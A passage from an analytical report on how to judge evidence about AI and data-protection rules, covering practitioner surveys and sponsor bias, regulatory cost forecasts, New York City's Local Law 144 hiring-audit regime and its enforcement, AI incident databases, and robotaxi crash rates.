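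The finding about access requests is more robust than the ranking, because people who overstate their hours in general are unlikely to understate this one task. The European regulators' questionnaire also suggests that most organisations receive few requests. But neither result refutes the Commission's complaint about abusive requests, which could heavily burden a few companies without showing up in the typical DPO's week. A sample of companies' request logs, with the time spent on each request, would show how common the problem is.

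Counting company hours also leaves out what the requests achieve. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers. It covers a European Trade Union Institute study that criticises the proposed GDPR changes.

Respondents also rated appointing and working with DPOs as light work and rather useful. noyb flagged possible bias, because the vast majority of respondents were DPOs. They were also badly placed to judge the workload, because an employer's cost of having a DPO includes the DPO's whole salary, while the DPO's own job is not extra work for the DPO.

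The same respondents were a better source on what happens inside companies. Among those working for organisations that decide how to use personal data, 82% said that risk assessments end in a predefined outcome. Of all respondents, 80.4% called the contracts that companies must sign with data contractors hardly enforceable and "paper compliance". The exact shares depend on who reads noyb's newsletter, but DPOs often advise on these assessments, which few outsiders see. If they are right, the Commission could cut some paperwork with little loss of protection, but it would first have to decide whether to fix the assessments instead.

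### Who gains from which answer

Practitioners sometimes answer surveys in ways meant to influence policy, budgets or their own reputation. Unlike self-selection, which affects who responds, this strategic reporting affects what respondents say, so random sampling and weighting don't remove it. The organisations that commission surveys also have interests, which affect what they ask and which results they put first.

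| Survey | Who answered | What the sponsor highlighted | Who gains from that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2024 | 500 decision-makers in an online poll | Regulation holds back innovation, and many firms have not prepared | Firms that want lighter rules, and consultants who sell preparation |
| ACT, 2025 | More than 1,000 small technology firms | Delays and lost money | Firms and platforms that want fewer rules |
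| European Commission, AI Pact survey, 2025 | 44 responses from companies that had pledged early compliance | Higher costs without standards | Firms that want a delay, and a Commission that had promised simplification |
| noyb, 2025 | 510 data protection professionals | People's rights cause little work | Campaigners who want rights kept and enforced |

In ACT | The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, the group's president openly urged American lawmakers to "avoid a culture of compliance". One member quoted in the report complained that Apple features reach the EU late. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding. ACT also passes on other people's polls, including reports of dissatisfaction that cannot be checked. In a submission on EU innovation policy, it cited a survey by the investment firm Atomico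 in which 53% of founders and investors were dissatisfied with the AI Act.

Compliance staff have mixed incentives. A DPO can gain by describing the work as heavy if they want a larger budget, or as light and useful if they fear that Parliament will abolish the duty. Vendors gain when customers feel unprepared, but they also need customers to believe that help is available. Deloitte, for example, warned companies against putting off the AI Act, then assured them that compliance was "not rocket science".

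In ACT's survey, 58% of European and British developers reported delays, compared with 44% of American ones. Part of this gap is probably real. If only 44% of the European and British developers had been delayed, one in four of the rest would have had to report a delay that didn't happen to bring the figure to 58%, which seems like a lot of exaggeration.

Answers that go against the respondent's interest deserve more weight. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, interviewed companies and civil society groups for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They held 15 interviews and a workshop in autumn 2025, with support from the German AI Association. The companies predictably complained about unclear rules and duplicate paperwork. But the researchers also recorded the themes of "calculated non-compliance", which companies gain nothing by admitting,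 and compliance as a competitive advantage. Likewise, 39% of Deloitte's respondents expected the AI Act to bring more legal certainty, while 35% did not.

### Forecasts and final bills

If companies and regulators habitually exaggerate the cost of rules, the rules should turn out cheaper than predicted. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) tested this by comparing forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The forecasts of total cost were too high in 14 cases and too low in only three.

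For the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, however, estimates of the cost *per unit*, such as the price of cutting a tonne of pollution, were often accurate, and they were too low about as often as too high. Estimates of total cost were too high largely because the rules brought about less change than the agencies had expected, partly because some firms did not comply. When a rule costs less because firms ignore it, it also does less good. Unit costs were consistently overestimated only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, where firms found cheaper methods than anyone had foreseen.

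Most of these forecasts came from regulators, who had their own reasons to get the numbers right or keep them low, so the forecasts are only indirect evidence about what companies tell pollsters. Harrington's follow-up, *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), found that agencies tended to overestimate benefits as well as costs, so anyone who uses this record to discount industry's complaints should also discount the promised benefits.

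Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals, is the best-known case in the other direction. It requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and auditors to check that assessment. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, estimated that the managers' part would cost about $91,000 a year per company. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, then surveyed its members, who in July 2004 expected to spend an average of $3.14 million in the first year. In March 2005, 217 companies with average revenues of $5 billion put the first-year cost at $4.36 million.

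The regulator's figure covered small companies as well as large ones and left out auditors' fees, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still very large. The finance chiefs had reason to exaggerate, yet their forecast was 28% below what they later reported. The forecast and the later figure came from the same association, so the later figure may also be inflated, but by then companies could take auditors' fees and consultants' invoices from their accounts.

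By the 2007 financial year, the average cost reported by the association's members had fallen to $1.7 million, after companies had learned the routine and regulators had relaxed the auditing standard. A survey in a rule's first year can therefore be accurate and still mislead about the rule's lasting cost. The AI Pact companies' figures may have this problem, because the AI Act's staff-training duty had applied for only seven months when they reported what it cost them. The Commission lowered their figures but counted the result as a saving in every year to 2029.

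### Asking firms that did not volunteer

Eurostat's annual survey of technology use avoids some of these problems. National statistical offices draw firms with ten or more employees from business registers, so a firm's opinion of AI law doesn't affect whether it receives the questionnaire. In years when the survey covers barriers, firms that have considered AI but don't use it can tick more than one reason from a list that includes unclear legal consequences, cost, lack of expertise, poor data, incompatible equipment, privacy concerns and ethical doubts. Firms that tick the legal reason have seen the alternatives, whereas a question about regulation alone encourages respondents to blame regulation.

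Only some firms reach that question, so the result needs careful reading. Suppose that, of 1,000 firms, 135 use AI, 100 have considered it and decided against it, and 50 of those 100 tick legal uncertainty. From the same 50 answers, a lobby group could report that the law put off half of firms, and a campaigner could report that it put off 5%.

Eurostat's question also misses firms that use AI and struggle with the rules, which are the ones ACT was interested in. It doesn't distinguish the AI Act from copyright or liability law, and firms can still answer strategically, although they have less to gain when a statistical office asks than when a lobby group does. In the Commission's spring 2025 consultation, 29 of the 90 companies called regulatory uncertainty a barrier to AI. Those companies had volunteered to discuss AI policy, so their 32% can't be used to estimate the share among European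 firms.

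## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that screens job applicants, has applied since 5 July 2023, so practitioners there can describe what employers have done. Companies that complained about the cost of the EU's AI Act were mostly describing duties that had not begun. In New York, researchers have also searched employers' websites and analysed the audits they found, and state auditors have tested how well the city enforces the law.

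### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote its detailed rules. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion, but only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the DCWP's rules if the employer does one of the following:

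- relies only on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement

Coverage depends on how an employer uses the software, so two employers with the same product can have different duties. In *New Research*, Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that helped to study the law, gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language. If the company says that a couple of other factors count equally, the law doesn't apply. An outsider couldn't know whether the hiring manager relies mostly on the AI's score.

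Employers with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, and post a summary of the latest audit on their website. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool and which characteristics it assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that continues all year can lead to at most $547,500 in fines. The law doesn't specify whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation.

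An employer whose audit finds bias must publish the result but doesn't have to do anything else about it. The city hoped publicity would lead applicants to avoid employers with bad audits, and that employers would then look for fairer software.

### The impact ratio

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for the same job. If the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it is 1 for the men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the women. When a tool only scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

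Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. In the example, selecting one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.78, below that threshold. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence they can take to a lawyer, and a federal discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines.

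### What the auditors saw

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who worked with the law between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. They complained that employers could decide for themselves whether their tools were covered. Some clients first asked whether an audit was worth the money. Groves and colleagues concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered themselves exempt.

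The auditors were most informative about how audits are done. Employers usually rent their software from a vendor, and the law puts no duties on vendors, so auditors had to negotiate for the data and sometimes ran into confidentiality agreements. Some clients had collected no data on sex or ethnicity and took this to mean that their tool couldn't be biased. Auditors often guessed these characteristics from people's names, although the DCWP's rules prohibit it. One client assumed that half of its applicants were women, because about half of the US population is. If an auditor makes the same assumption about the people the tool selected, the impact ratio is exactly 1 even if the tool favored one sex.

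One auditor admitted that, with so little guidance on choosing data, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but denied doing so. Neither a reader of the published table nor a researcher who only collected tables could tell whether someone else had.

The interviews also help explain why there were so few tables to collect. In the companion study *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Auditors also said that, in their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. A lawyer might well advise a client with such a tool to keep the audit private and risk the city's fine.

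Auditors would gain customers from a broader law, so their complaints about the narrow definition should be discounted somewhat. Their admissions about invented data deserve more weight because they make the auditors' own product look worse. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe similar problems with data and with the impact ratio itself. They work for Eticas, an auditing company that built software to help employers comply, so they too were criticising a law that brings them business. Some of the researchers behind *Auditing Work* had commented on the city's draft rules as part of civil society groups, so they were not neutral either.

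Even honest auditors can't say how common any of this is. The researchers found them through published audits, their own contacts and recommendations from other interviewees. More importantly, auditors meet only employers that have at least considered an audit, so they miss those that never heard of the law or decided at once that they were exempt.

Several auditors did see improvements. One said the law had led clients to think about responsible AI and to change how they discussed it internally. This could be the start of the change in conduct that the law depends on, and a search of websites would miss it. But some auditors also sell advice on responsible AI, which two of them described as more lucrative than the audits.

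### The search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues looked for the documents themselves. About four months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, offered popular internships or already published an audit. The list leaned towards professional jobs, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants.

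| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the study doesn't show this. An employer might have posted nothing because:

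- it doesn't use such a tool
- it uses one but hasn't heard of the law
- it has decided that its tool isn't covered
- it is still looking for an auditor
- it has had an audit and is keeping the result private
- it sends the notice to candidates by email or post, as the law allows
- it posted the documents somewhere the students didn't find them

Some of these reasons are lawful and others are not, but outsiders can't tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a term that describes what the public can know and is not a judgement on the employer. Researchers can count employers that comply, but not employers that don't, because nobody knows how many the law covers.

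The compliance rate depends on how many employers used covered tools, which is unknown. If only the 14 employers that posted audits used them, every covered employer in New York with open jobs complied with the duty to publish. If half of the 267 used them, about one in ten complied. The 14 may also include employers that the law doesn't cover, because some companies comply when they don't have to. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer claiming that its tool was not covered.

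The students' search also missed some documents. The researchers followed up with a short survey asking employers to correct errors. Consumer Reports emailed it to 387 employers, and 26 completed it. This was a practitioner survey of a sort, though a very small one. Two of the 26 supplied audits that the students had not found. If the other 361 employers had missing audits at the same rate, there would be about 28 more. That is probably an overestimate, because employers with an audit to show had more reason to reply.

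Of the 26 employers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That answer is as ambiguous as a missing audit, because it could come from a firm that reads every application by hand or from one that ranks thousands of applicants by software and says the ranking is not its main criterion. As with the founders and the AI Act's risk classes, a better questionnaire would have asked what the software does and left the legal question to lawyers. One employer gave a much more informative answer, saying that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law.

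The search did show that applicants can't make much use of the law. Students who knew exactly what they were looking for went through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit, often without success. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Applicants who don't know that the audits exist would do worse, so they are unlikely to have put much pressure on employers.

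### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, collected every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central list. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found nine such ratios among 386, or about 2%, and thought employers might be hiding bad results. Both findings can be true because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, one for every combination of sex and race the auditor examined. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, about half of the reports would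 contain at least one (1 − 0.977³⁰). Low ratios probably cluster in the worst tools, which would reduce the share of reports containing one.

The 53% also weakens the idea that employers publish only flattering audits. Some clearly do withhold bad ones, as the auditors reported, and one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students' search began. But many organisations published at least one low ratio, though some of these were vendors, which the law doesn't require to publish anything. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than between men and women as a whole. Groups in these comparisons can be small, so a few people can change the ratio a lot.

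A bigger problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

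s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 = 0.27 to 90/150 = 0.6. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, while the published audit would show 0.8.

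On this basis, 70% of the published ratios could have a true value below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share falls to 28%. The 70% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many tools are biased, but it does show that many of the audits can't rule out a ratio below 0.8.

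Some audits reveal little about the employer that posted them. The city allows auditors to combine data from many employers that use the same software, so an employer's audit may include little or none of its own hiring data. Where there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and in one audit, applicants' scores came from a random number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so they can't reveal bias in the tool.

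Combining data from different jobs can also hide bias. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for a warehouse job, and 20 of 100 Black applicants and 30 of 100 white applicants for a finance job. In total it advances 70 of 200 from each group, which gives an impact ratio of 1. For the finance job alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.67. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes the economist Sarah Bana describing roughly this pattern. Bana co-wrote *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of real decisions by one vendor's software on about 4 million applications. It found evidence of discrimination against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, and about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The study doesn't measure the effect of Local Law 144, but an auditor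 could follow the city's rules on combining data and miss this kind of bias.

The yearly requirement is also hard to check. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. The other organisations may have ignored the law, stopped using the tool or moved the file.

### State auditors check the regulator

The city's enforcement record was nearly empty for the law's first two years. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the DCWP, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. As with GDPR fines, a short record could mean that employers obey or that nobody checks. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, investigated which it was by examining the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and published the results in December 2025.

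The DCWP relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that complaints were extremely rare, and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives the total as two in two years. The state auditors called 311, the city's public hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The auditors made only 12 calls, according to the vendor's post, so the true failure rate could be between about 43% and 95%, but even 43% would be bad.

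Applicants faced other obstacles before they reached the hotline. They are supposed to learn about a tool from the employer's own notice, and they can't complain about a tool they don't know about, so an employer that ignores the law entirely is the least likely to attract a complaint. Suppose employers unlawfully use unaudited tools on 10,000 applicants. If 2% of them find out, and 5% of those know about the law and complain, there are ten complaints. If the hotline fails to pass on three quarters of them, the DCWP receives two or three. It could receive the same number in a city where almost every employer obeyed the law.

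The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the DCWP had reviewed. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases, including problems with the data, the independence of the company's auditor and the way the company posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied technical expertise.

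The figure of 17 out of 32 counts potential violations, and nobody has ruled on them. Timko and Schmidt don't say that each was at a different company, so the figure doesn't show that 53% of the companies broke the law. But even if only six of the 17 were genuine, the DCWP would have caught at most one in six. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about the regulator than about employers.

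The 32 employers that the DCWP checked were an unusual group because all had already published audits, so they were making some effort to comply. The DCWP took their names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU. Its check could not detect violations by employers that had posted nothing, where the most serious violations would be. The state auditors searched federal discrimination cases and complaints for other companies that the law might cover, and recommended that the DCWP do the same.

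The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it was unlikely to find any with a hotline that lost most of the test complaints and a review of companies that had already published. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better training and tracking of complaints, and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations without them. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that it did. The DCWP said it relied on complaints because it lacked resources.

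An audit of a regulator is biased towards finding faults, because that is the auditors' job. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, so they have an interest in alarming employers. DCI produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the state auditors may have been criticising some of its work. But anyone can repeat a hotline test or reread 32 web pages, which makes these findings easier to trust than any party's opinion.

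### Enforcement in 2026

The city is more willing to enforce the law than it was during the audit. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, which should include this one.

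WilmerHale advises companies to list their hiring tools, but most of the priorities it describes are consumer issues such as hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. As a law firm that defends companies, it also has a reason to make enforcement sound imminent. The law was still in effect in August, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, cited the Comptroller's findings in a briefing on AI rules for employers.

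### Has hiring become less biased?

No published study appears to have measured whether Local Law 144 made hiring in New York less biased. Wright and colleagues concluded that the law's design makes this impossible to know, because researchers can't tell which employers use covered tools. The published audits don't answer the question either, because they start when the law does and there are no earlier figures for comparison. Where two years of audits exist, the auditors often chose their data differently each time. If a ratio rises from 0.7 to 0.85, the tool may have improved, or a different set of employers may have supplied the data.

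Even good data on hiring tools would not show how fairly employers treat applicants without them. An employer that stopped using such software in New York may have replaced it with people who are more biased or less biased, and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters. Using fewer tools would reduce bias from software, but applicants care about being treated fairly whether software or a person assesses them.

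Auditors and HR staff can't tell us whether the law changed hiring across the city, because each sees only a small part of that hiring. To find out, a researcher would need employers' records of who applied and who advanced, from before and after July 2023, including records from employers that have never posted an audit.

The city could ask for such records. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study and public report on how algorithmic tools, including the hiring tools covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. If the study covers only people who already have jobs, it will miss the applicants the software rejected.

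## AI incident records

New York City's law produced audits and a handful of complaints, but no count of the people whom biased software had turned away. Incident records are meant to count harm directly. Effective rules should reduce incidents, but the records are an imperfect check on a compliance officer's claim that AI rules are working. They include only cases that someone noticed, recognised as an AI failure and reported, and a new rule can change how often people do each of these.

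### How the public collections gather cases

The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

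Contributors send cases to the database, mostly as news articles, and human editors sort them into separate incidents. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so the contents depend partly on what a small group happens to read. The OECD's monitor is more automated. A news platform groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a lawsuit months after an accident can create a second entry for the same accident.

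These methods can badly distort a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The opposite problem, missing cases, is larger. For a harm to enter a public database, someone must detect it, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. If each of these six steps keeps 70% of cases, about 12% reach the database (0.7⁶). A shocking chatbot reply to an American user gets through easily, but a credit model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably doesn't.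 *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that records also undercount harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, because there is rarely a single event to report.

### Reports that the law requires

Laws that require companies to report incidents can capture cases that journalists don't cover. They can also produce better evidence, because companies hold the activity logs and system details that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found missing from the public databases. But these requirements are new and mostly narrow, and little of what companies report will become public.

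Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty was due to start in August 2026 but has probably had little effect so far, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance and a reporting template in autumn 2025. Article 55 sets a separate duty for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

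The definition leaves companies a lot of judgement, and DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of its vague terms. For example, if a hiring tool rejects too many women, its provider must report this only if it breaches discrimination law, so the provider must first conclude that its own tool's results are unlawful. For general-purpose models, the Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

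California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, but only to developers of the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as covering catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so a biased hiring tool would fall outside it. Developers and the public can file reports confidentially through a portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office. From 2027, Cal OES must send anonymised summaries to the legislature and the governor each year. New York State's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

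Neither the EU nor California requires individual incident reports to be made public. Researchers who want to know whether AI rules reduce harm will therefore depend for some time on incident collections based on news coverage.

### What 480 incidents can show about compliance

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* compares 480 records from the AI Incident Database with the AI Act, the GDPR and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. The researchers started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that didn't fit.

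For each duty, an automated method searched the news reports for certain words and the database for certain entries. Words about a recall, suspension or shutdown, for example, counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system. The method then gave each incident one of four labels for each duty: compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or insufficient evidence.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after selling them. The researchers' main result was that they found no evidence of such monitoring in 370 of the 480 incidents (77.1%), which they called non-compliance. They put 92.2% of the 219 incidents covered by the GDPR under "insufficient evidence".

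These two results sound very different, but both may reflect what news articles leave out. Journalists who write about a faulty system seldom describe the company's monitoring routine or its data protection paperwork. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which analysed 9,705 incident articles, acknowledges that such articles show only what organisations made public or what courts, regulators and journalists exposed. If the researchers had treated missing information about Article 72 as they treated missing information about the GDPR, much of the 77.1% could also have been classed as "insufficient evidence".

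The incidents behind the 77.1% figure also happened before Article 72 began to apply, so the companies were not breaking it. The GDPR figures include only incidents where that law applied, but the AI Act figure covers all 480, including those involving systems that were not high-risk or not on sale in the EU.

For some duties, this method would find failure even if every company obeyed. The researchers saw no sign of a formal report in 82.9% of the incidents that they thought Article 73 would cover, but the Act doesn't require authorities to publish those reports. They found evidence of a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's risk assessment for sensitive uses of data, in only 0.4% of incidents, but companies don't have to publish these either. An outsider who reads the news can't tell whether a company skipped an assessment or did a pointless one. The DPOs who answered noyb's 2025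 survey gave a more useful account. Most said that such assessments do take place but end in a predefined outcome.

Keyword coding also misclassifies articles, since one reporting that a company had *no* monitoring still contains the word "monitoring". The researchers had not checked their coding against expert judgement, though they recommended doing so.

They considered their most important finding to be that companies complied with Article 72 much more often when they had detected the incident themselves. Of the 24 incidents that companies detected internally, 87.5% were at least partially compliant, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected. The researchers warned that 24 cases are few and that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that the detection method was one of the two things they used to code compliance. Their coding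 therefore made an incident more likely to count as compliant if the company had found it, so the gap is weak evidence of what monitoring achieves.

The last problem is that the database contains only failures, which better coding would not fix. Suppose 2,000 companies use AI and half of them monitor it. Monitoring prevents most incidents, so 10 of the 1,000 companies that monitor have a public incident, compared with 90 of the 1,000 that don't. Now suppose only 200 companies monitor and monitoring does nothing, so 5% of companies have an incident either way. That gives 10 incidents among the 200 and 90 among the other 1,800. In both cases, the database shows 100 incidents, 90 of them at companies without monitoring. To tell a rule that prevents most harm from one that prevents none, researchers also need data on the companies that had no incidents.

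### Why counts can rise when a rule works

A rule that requires reporting, or that makes staff more alert, can raise the number of recorded incidents while it reduces harm. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in the year before a rule and people report 10% of them, so the record shows 100. The rule then prevents a fifth of the incidents, leaving 800, and raises the share reported to 30%. The record now shows 240 incidents, a rise of 140%, even though the actual number fell by 20%.

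A small rise in reporting can hide a real fall in incidents. Suppose a rule cuts incidents from 1,000 to 800, and people reported 10% of them before the rule. If they now report 12.5%, the record still shows 100 incidents. If they report 13%, it shows 104, and the rule appears to have failed.

Practitioners can also mistake better recording for an increase in incidents. A compliance officer whose company starts an incident log because of a new law will go from seeing no incidents to seeing dozens. If a survey then asks whether AI has become safer, the officer could honestly say no.

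Reporting can also fall while harm rises. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public interest in AI pushes counts up, but that individual failures get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. Its researchers suspect that growing underreporting is the stronger effect. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals. That works for an annual poll of the same kinds of people, where the bias should stay similar, but a reporting duty is designed to change the bias in incident counts from year to year.

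Even a complete count of incidents would need to be compared with how much people use AI. If an AI system causes twice as many accidents while ten times as many people use it, each use has become much safer. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data to estimate that American users had 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, bad responses rose by about two thirds, while their share of such conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

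These numbers are rough because they depend on the assumption that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT and on OpenAI's own judgement of which replies were good. But they show how little the news covers. Over the two years, the estimated bad responses ran into the millions, while the OECD's monitor had four individual cases.

### Crash reports and miles driven

Incident records are much better for automated vehicles. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes that caused injury or certain damage if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. These systems do all the driving under set conditions, as in a robotaxi. Companies must also report more serious crashes involving driver assistance, where a human has to stay alert.

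The number of crashes has grown quickly. In the presentation *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, NHTSA analyst Wiacek (2026) counted 148 crashes of automated cars and other light vehicles in 2022, 495 in 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025. By August 2026, companies had made 3,773 filings on automated driving since the order began. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced these to 2,450 separate crashes by removing updates, duplicates, crashes in parking lots and cases in which the system was not driving.

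Mengesha and colleagues reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but they estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. The rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4.

The rate depends on an estimate of mileage. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, so Mengesha and colleagues scaled up figures published by the robotaxi company Waymo, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry (49% and 68%). The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 using only the lower share and about 7.5 using only the higher one. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the fall seems real. Its size is less certain, partly because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025.

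These vehicles are also hard to compare with human drivers because companies must report scrapes that no human driver would mention to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 22% of the crashes. The three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that car insurers fund. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places and years. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the comparison covered roughly 50 million miles.

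| What the rate counts | Crashes per million miles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA, four cities | 4.8–6.3 | *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) |
| Waymo crashes serious enough for a police report | 1.28 | TechSpot, on Teoh and colleagues |
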